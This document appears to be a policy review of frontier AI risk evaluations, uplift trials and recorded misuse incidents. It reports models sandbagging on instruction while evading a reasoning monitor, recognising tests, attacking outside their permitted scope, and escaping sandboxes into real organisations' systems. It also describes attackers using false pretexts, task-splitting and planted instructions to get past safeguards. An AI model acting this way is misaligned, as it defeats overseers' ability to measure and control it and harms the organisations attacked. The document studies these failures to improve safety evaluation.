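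These estimates support frequent retesting. If the trend continued, a year-old rating would describe a model that could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as a current model could.

### Undefended targets

AISI's cyber ranges have no security staff who respond to attacks, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

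Some evidence suggests that defences matter. Mythos Preview failed to find new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches, according to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. In Irregular's isolated tests, Astra averaged 100% on network attacks but 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. If those evasion tasks are a fair guide to avoiding detection, Astra's advantage over Sol may be smaller on a network with good monitoring.

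Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of harm. It is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because OpenAI's safeguards, the time attackers need to adopt a tool, and ordinary security measures could all have limited the harm.

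AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Until results from these are available, developers can test against patched commercial software, as OpenAI and Irregular did. Those results still depend on the exact test setup. In one of Irregular's successful browser attacks, the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over an ordinary user's computer.

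### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in normal use. It could do badly on purpose to hide an ability and get a lower risk rating, which is called sandbagging. It could also behave well because it expects to be watched, or act recklessly because it takes the situation to be unreal.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 28% of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

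AISI had the same difficulty when it tested whether Astra would stay within its permitted targets. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs in which the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

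For capability ratings, sandbagging is the more serious concern. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment does not show that Astra hid an ability in the tests behind its rating.

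One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work and simulated the results of Astra's actions. A judge model then saw pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and was asked to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

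OpenAI also compared the models after removing cases in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, similar to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This is reassuring, but it can't exclude cases in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it. For dangerous abilities, testers can compare results across several kinds of task and investigate any surprisingly low score, such as when a model that builds browser exploits fails at basic web attacks.

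### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers often give outside testers an early version because the final one isn't ready, so a rating can be out of date before launch. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions of the model under the same name. Anyone who received the later version but relied on the April score would probably have underestimated its abilities. AISI warns that large jumps in ability do not always require a new model release.

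Safeguards can create an even larger difference. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's requests to create proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access tier for defensive work. The residual-risk rating therefore needs a test of each version the developer plans to sell.

OpenAI did some of this testing with ExploitBench. Previously reported jailbreaks did not produce a successful exploit against the safeguarded model. Testers searching for new jailbreaks did get the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against those jailbreaks. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These results suggest that the repairs worked against known jailbreaks, but the new ones are a reason to keep testing after launch.

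A developer that can't repeat every test on the final version could rerun a small set chosen in advance, such as ten difficult exploits and ten attempts on one range. If the results are clearly better than before, it should repeat the full assessment. If they look the same, the sample may be too small to show a real difference, so the developer should also check what changed between versions. More training on security work justifies another month of tests, but a new user interface probably doesn't.

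Before accepting a score, testers should read the activity logs to check that the model stayed within the test and reached its goal by a permitted route. During an AISI evaluation that began on 25 July, models exceeded the permitted scope in 19 cases, two of them involving Sol, according to OpenAI.

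## Trials of people with and without AI help

A model that scores well on a biology or hacking test may be of little use to a beginner who asks the wrong questions or can't tell when the answers are mistaken. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the AI to some people and not to others, set everyone the same task, and compare the results.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. It reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. But nobody assigned the teams at random, so the strong teams that used agents might have done just as well without them.

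The control group, which works without the product, should have whatever an attacker could otherwise use. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with web searches alone, 25% with a free open-weight model and 30% with a new product. The product's uplift is 20 percentage points over web searches, but only 5 over the free model. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, so a control group with web access and no AI suits its ratings. A's maker would learn more from a control group with free scanners and an open-weight model, because criminals already have both.

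AI can also make people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

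The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask other people for help. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The researchers blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the participants' samples did not know which group each came from.

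The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it. Given the control group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting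 a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The trial is good evidence against the large effect that the experts expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

### How AI can help with steps but not the whole task

On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and more people in the AI group than in the control group reached 21 of those steps.

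Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range, and there is an 85.5% probability that AI improves success at all. This is a reason to suspect that AI helped, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

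A gain on one task can easily disappear in the count of people who finish the whole workflow. If a workflow had only two tasks, cell culture at the success rates above and a harder task that one person in ten completes in either group, about 6.9% of the AI group and 5.5% of the control group would finish. That is roughly five people compared with four, so a little bad luck could reverse the order even though the AI had helped.

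The models gave participants usable instructions for cell culture, an easy task, but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder one, so AI may also have helped with the first task and misled people on the second. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the transcripts, found frequent incorrect advice, and argue that a lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of what held the beginners back may already be gone.

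Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The control group succeeded at cell culture much more often than the trial's researchers expected, which supports this argument. But only a handful of people completed all three core tasks, which suggests that harder laboratory work is still a serious obstacle for beginners.

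AI's advantage looks much larger when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners weren't getting the best available answers. Using this result in a checklist to predict success in a laboratory would probably exaggerate the uplift.

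### Trials behind developers' biology ratings

Few developers publish trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, lists one only for Anthropic. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), the company ran a laboratory trial of basic biology procedures in 2024, which showed no sign that Claude improved performance.

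In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude without its usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then released the model with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Claude would help people who had basic scientific training acquire such weapons. The trial didn't test laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues' participants struggled with, so it better supports rating the model as a precaution than rating it as a demonstrated risk.

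In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists. Each had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and were significantly better than the control group's. Anthropic had set its threshold for notable ability at fewer than 1.8 failures, and no participant produced a complete protocol.

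The control group had only six people, and comparisons between models are even less reliable. Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while those with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model was probably not worse. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours and the Opus 4.6 group had three, which may explain part of the gap.

Some exercises that developers describe as uplift trials have no control group. In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists all used the model to write catastrophic scenarios, and experts judged how much it had helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes five biologists who worked with AI specialists on a defence against an invented crop disease. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but this was untested because nobody tried the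 task without it. A checklist should record such results as expert opinion.

CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic's written trials are more relevant to it than Hong and colleagues' trial because the written trials involve trained biologists. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested either trained biologists or 2026 models.

### Trials of help with cyberattacks

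*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks, each with several stages. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

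Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so the larger gain for novices may be due to chance. Novices gained most on the early questions, perhaps because AI taught them enough to get started or encouraged them to continue.

The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured something close to the residual risk of a model served to users with its safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues measured how much models helped with safety classifiers off. A checklist should record results from these two kinds of trial in separate rows.

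| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Outcome | Interval or significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | 153 beginners | Three core laboratory tasks | AI and internet; internet only | 5.2% and 6.6% succeeded | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, later estimate | Same people | A typical laboratory task | Same groups | 1.4 times as likely to succeed with AI | 0.74 to 2.62 |
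| Zhang and colleagues | Beginners | Eight sets of biology tasks on a computer | AI; internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written acquisition plan | AI and internet; internet only | Higher scores with AI | Very small groups |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Written virology protocol | AI; internet only | 4.3 of 18 critical failures with AI | Significantly better than control |
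| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Three simulated cyberattacks | AI; no AI | Gains of 18 and 5 points on the easiest attack | Mostly not significant |

RAND later gave the same challenges to newer AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each, for under $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

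Researchers ran the agent themselves and nobody defended the targets, so this was not an uplift trial. But the agent did nearly all the work, so a novice who could install it would probably not do much worse. RAND published the human trial on 28 May and the new result four weeks later. Anyone who rated a new agent's cyber risk as low based on the May report would have been relying on evidence that was already out of date.

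### Cost, ethics and delay

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its authors (METR, 2026). The cost is about 0.1% of yearly revenue for B's maker but almost 5% for A's. The post argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Companies could share the cost or leave the trials to government institutes.

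Researchers also have to avoid teaching people something dangerous or publishing a useful guide to it, so Hong and colleagues used tasks that stood in for dangerous work. An ethics board approved the trial, and an advisory group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks before authorising publication. Two funders each had a representative in this group, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an interest in the result, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder to switch to a more convenient one later.

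Trials are slow compared with product launches. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and participants received two of them partway through. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the trial's evidence about people was more than a year old.

METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with automated tests of each new model in between. The trials would show whether those tests still predict what people can do. This works for a model behind an API but not for one with published weights, because only the developer of the API model can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

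### When a checklist can use an earlier trial

If a trial found that a model gave people substantial uplift, the developer should assume that people will do at least as well with a more capable version, unless the safeguards or tools have changed. It can keep the higher risk rating without repeating the trial.

A null result from a trial of a weaker model doesn't show that a stronger one is safe. Even models released a few months apart may differ too much for one result to apply to both. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. In June it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this a "much less clear judgment" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

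A null result from an uplift trial can also apply to a less capable model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, is less capable than Anthropic's larger models, according to its *System Card* (2026). If a large trial had found little uplift from a stronger model with the same tools, repeating it for Sonnet 5 would probably waste money. Anthropic's September system card says the company may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the capability frontier. The earlier trial still has to be large enough to detect a worrying effect, so a null result from ten people would be of little use.

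The users and tools must match too. A trial in which beginners used B as a chatbot would be weak evidence about A, which can run an attack itself. A's maker could run its own small trial, using a design from EURECOM (2025). Researchers there had 24 experts and 24 novices each solve one reverse-engineering challenge with AI and another without it. Because each person acts as their own control, differences in skill between people matter less.

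Suppose A's maker hires 20 software developers with no experience of attacks for two days at $800 a day each, or $32,000 in total wages. If 12 of them exploited a flaw only with A and one did so only without it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003). If the results were about equal, the trial would be too small to rule out a moderate effect, so A's maker should decide beforehand that such a result will not lower the rating.

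## Misuse and incidents recorded after the assessments

Trials measure what volunteers can do with a model under a researcher's rules. To check whether a rating proved accurate after launch, a reviewer also needs records of what attackers did with the model. Developers write most of these records and rarely name the model version, which makes it hard to match a case to an earlier rating.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

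In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

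The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, when to use stolen credentials and which data to keep.

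Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it did not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operator therefore did between about 1% and 14% of that job by time but a much larger share by decisions, because Claude did not start the real attack until a person approved it. The estimate is good evidence that the attackers automated most of the labour, but not that the campaign could have run without human operators.

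Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's report names the product but not the model version behind it. The omission hardly matters for evaluating the cyber assessment. Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyber as an area to investigate but set no threshold, so the checklist had no rating that the campaign could disprove.

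Anthropic did have warning signs. Its announcement of the case refers to evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that models had begun to beat people in some hacking competitions that year, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). But without a threshold, no particular test result would have required stronger safeguards.

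OpenAI's definition of High would have helped a reviewer more. GTG-1002 came close to the automated operations in that definition, although most of its attacks failed and people approved the main steps. A reviewer who had tested Claude Code with an attacker's tools that summer might have rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High for cybersecurity five months after Anthropic found the campaign.

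The safeguards stopped the campaign only after the group had broken into some organisations. Claude accepted the false story, and Anthropic noticed the campaign only because the suspicious activity continued. Graham seems to have testified that detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, though the transcript is garbled at this point. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, which ended the campaign.

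### Doubts about the report

Several security experts questioned Anthropic's account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the account a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders use to check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

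The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems because outsiders could not confirm the number of victims or the share of automated work without them. The accusations about motive are weaker. LeCun worked for a competitor, and although Anthropic may benefit from making its models look powerful, it also had to admit that a hostile state had used its product for espionage. Graham also repeated the main claims under oath.

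The attackers' methods partly resolve Tentler's doubt. Their tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, and Graham told Congress that Anthropic saw no new methods of attack. The attackers needed Claude to do routine work many times over, and other users could have gotten it to do the same work. That would explain how a campaign could be both highly automated and technically unremarkable.

The most useful detail for A's maker is that GTG-1002 falsely claimed to be doing authorised security tests, which is what A's legitimate customers do. Refusing requests based on their stated purpose would not have stopped this group, but requiring the target's owner to confirm the test might have.

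### Cyberattacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking operators used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group's agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

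In a second case, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The attacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets and stole material including about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which contained people's political opinions. The attacker then built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

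Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, given how much data one person processed, but nobody observed the same activist working without AI, and Anthropic does not establish how skilled the activist already was. The case is therefore better evidence of what a person can do with AI than of how much the AI helped.

The activist used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the model, to run the campaign for a month. An account check covers only the customer who owns the key, so it doesn't detect a thief using it. B's maker therefore needs to watch for sudden changes in how each customer uses the model, and A's maker needs to protect its own key to B.

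Anthropic says the 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but does not name the versions used in the cyberattacks. Its policy still had no cyber threshold, so outsiders can't use these cases to judge whether its ratings were right. The cases do suggest that leaving cyber out of the table was a mistake, since the company repeatedly found serious misuse in that area.

The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which had stronger safeguards or restricted access. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The public could use Fable 5 for little more than two of the nine months the report covers, because of its June release and the export directive. Attackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards.

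### Biology cases

In biology, Anthropic connects some misuse to earlier evaluations. It had concluded that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The models' safeguards were meant mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country it does not serve had used Claude for several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but it could also help someone make one. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited uplift, mostly helping with clerical work, data analysis and study design.

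If that judgement is correct, the low rating was accurate. But the company that made the original rating also judged the later uplift, and it has not published the conversations. Outside biologists could usefully review a sample of them in confidence.

A case involving Claude Opus 5 is harder to score. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used the model to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

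In both cases, the location control was the one that clearly failed. The bird flu researcher reached Claude through rented servers in the US, and the reseller served more than a dozen customers through one account. To catch such failures, a checklist's biology row should record how well the developer can tell who is asking and from where, as well as what the model refuses.

### Harms that the capability tables leave out

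OpenAI's threat reports contain many cases outside its capability table. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has eight case studies, of which three concern scams, four covert influence operations, and one "virtual targeting". OpenAI's framework does not rate models for scams or persuasion. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation, in which accounts with invented American and Chinese immigrant identities encouraged an influencer who criticised the US. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks.

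Leaving influence operations out of a table of catastrophic risks is defensible, because Anthropic found that most of the operations it disrupted drew little or no real engagement. One network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites without reaching a noticeable audience. But a smaller company could copy OpenAI's capability table without its other policies and have nothing that covers these harms.

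In one case of fraud, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 of them over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the studio's scheme. The product would probably have passed a test that scored conversations one at a time.

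None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta has a category for conventional weapons either. In northern Yemen, a group used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. This misuse led Anthropic to develop tests for conventional weapons work alongside its September report. The company also recently added classifiers for such work.

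In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. This is a clearer omission, because none of the five frameworks has a row for it, and a reviewer could have filled in every row correctly and still approved the feature. The harm also falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so it would not qualify for a row.

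The usual uplift comparison might not have helped, because other software could already make such images and a reviewer could have concluded that Grok added little. But xAI had connected Grok to the social network X, where users could request an altered photograph and spread it in the same place. Making the images easy to create and share publicly contributed more to the harm than any new ability did.

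A checklist can cover this misuse with a row for harm to identifiable people and a simple test. Before launch, testers could ask the product, in many different wordings, to alter photographs of consenting adult volunteers. The company could decide in advance to delay the image feature if the product complied even once. This test would cost far less than a biology trial, and a reviewer could easily foresee the misuse it checks for.

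### Matching the cases to the assessments

| Case | Earlier assessment | Later event | Area on the checklist? | Was the rating right? | Did safeguards fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Claude Code | Tests showed rising cyber ability; no formal threshold | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | Only as an area to investigate | No rating to judge | Yes, until Anthropic detected the campaign |
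| Russian espionage, Claude | No cyber threshold; model version unknown | More than 20 targets; identity records stolen | No | No rating to judge | Yes |
| French-speaking activist, Claude | As above | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | No | No rating to judge | Yes; stolen keys got around account checks |
| Bird flu research, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | 2025 models well below the level of meaningful expert help | Help with analysis and study design | Yes | Probably, on Anthropic's own judgement | Location check failed; classifiers kept the work off stronger models |
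| Orthopoxvirus proposal, Opus 5 | Anthropic could no longer rule out meaningful help from its recent models | Full grant application in about an hour | Yes | Unclear; no known harm | Location check failed; classifiers allowed the request |
| Rocket guidance software, Claude | No tests for conventional weapons until 2026 | Failed field test | No | No rating to judge | Partly |
| Sexualised images, Grok | No such row in the five frameworks compared | Images of real people made without consent | Largely omitted | No rating to judge | Yes |

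None of these cases clearly shows a developer testing a model for an area of misuse, rating the risk low and then discovering that attackers had used the model to do great harm. This is partly because threat reports rarely name model versions. But in most of the cases, the area had no threshold, so it had no rating. This suggests that a developer should spend some of its testing budget looking for areas missing from its checklist before making the existing ratings more precise.

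### Break-ins during testing

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious customer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing a test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had done something similar three times.

A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar summarises Anthropic's disclosure that three models gained unauthorised access to the internet and entered the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model reached the internet from the test environment of Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The letter calls for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules to prevent further incidents.

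These incidents are evidence about the product, because an agent that goes beyond its permitted targets during a test might do so for a customer too. They don't belong in a count of customer misuse, since nobody had bought the product and the testers did not intend to attack the victims.

A launch checklist would have come too late to prevent the break-ins, which happened before or outside a release. A developer might also never release an internal research model. The first review therefore needs to happen before the developer gives a capable agent tools and a network connection, even if the launch is months away. OpenAI's framework partly does this, since some of its cyber safeguards apply before release.

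A review before testing can be short. The reviewers should name who is responsible for the test network, even when an outside evaluator runs it. Before the agent starts, someone who didn't build the sandbox should try to reach the internet from inside it. A monitor should raise an alarm during the test, because staff who read the log a week later can learn how a break-in happened but are too late to stop it. The reviewers should agree on who may shut the test down and who will contact a victim. For A, all of this might take one engineer a day.

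Test environments also need protection from outsiders. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in another AI company's automated evaluation sandbox, which then exposed its API keys. The attacker used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies over the next four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not gain access to it.

The launch review is still useful after such incidents if the developer has found them by then. Anthropic released Mythos 5 seven weeks before it disclosed the break-ins. If Mythos 5 entered the outside system before its release and nobody had noticed, whoever approved the release did not know one of the most important facts about the model. The reviewer should therefore search the complete test logs for contact with outside systems before sign-off, and not rely only on the incidents that staff have reported.

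### Ratings and later harm

In principle, a two-by-two table could summarise how well ratings predict harm. The cells below show why the public record is hard to interpret.

| | Serious harm on record | No serious harm on record |
|---|---|---|
| Rated or treated as dangerous | The warning was right, but the safeguards were too weak. No clear example among the customer misuse cases above | The safeguards worked, the warning was a false alarm, or nobody found the harm. Example: cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5 |
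| Rated below the threshold, or not rated | The review missed the danger. Example: Claude Code and GTG-1002 | The low rating was right, or nobody found the harm. Example: Sonnet 4 and the bird flu research |

If the top left cell included testing incidents, it would contain Mythos 5, which entered a real organisation's systems even though Anthropic had restricted the model for its cyber abilities. The right-hand column is the main difficulty because each of its cells combines good outcomes with failures that look the same to outsiders.

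The number that reviewers would most like to have is the miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous products that a review rated too low:

miss rate = dangerous products rated low ÷ all dangerous products

Suppose 20 products could give attackers serious uplift. Reviewers rate 16 of them high-risk and four low-risk, so the true miss rate is 4/20, or 20%. Safeguards then prevent serious harm from 14 of the products rated high-risk, but the other two and all four rated low-risk cause serious harm. Counting only the six products that caused serious harm would give a miss rate of 4/6, or 67%.

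If investigators find the harm from both highly rated products but from only one of the others, the apparent rate falls to 1/3. If the company keeps that one case private, the rate falls to zero. The reviews were equally good in every version of this example, and the result changed only because the safeguards, detection and disclosure differed.

### What the public record leaves out

Even companies that look for misuse don't detect all of it. The largest public sample comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many it missed or whether they used the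 models differently.

Some attackers are especially hard to detect. One reseller in Anthropic's biology cases sent requests through a service that does not retain customers' data, which limited what Anthropic could review afterwards. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after an outside research group sent it a tip. A developer that publishes a model's weights may see nothing of what people do with their own copies.

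OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. If those models belong to different companies, each developer might see only parts that look harmless. For example, if one company's model helped with reconnaissance and a rival's model wrote the exploit, the first company could honestly report no serious misuse.

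Public records rarely show the harm that safeguards prevent, but Anthropic describes one case. It says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cyber tasks to train its own model, but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. A separate record for each model would show that the safeguards protected Fable, but not that some of the risk moved to other models.

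Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. It withheld the countries and institutions in the biology cases to protect the scientists, which is a good reason, but the missing details prevent outsiders from checking the company's judgement. Commercial motives can also affect what a company publishes. A dramatic case can advertise a model's power or support a call for regulation, while an embarrassing one may stay private.

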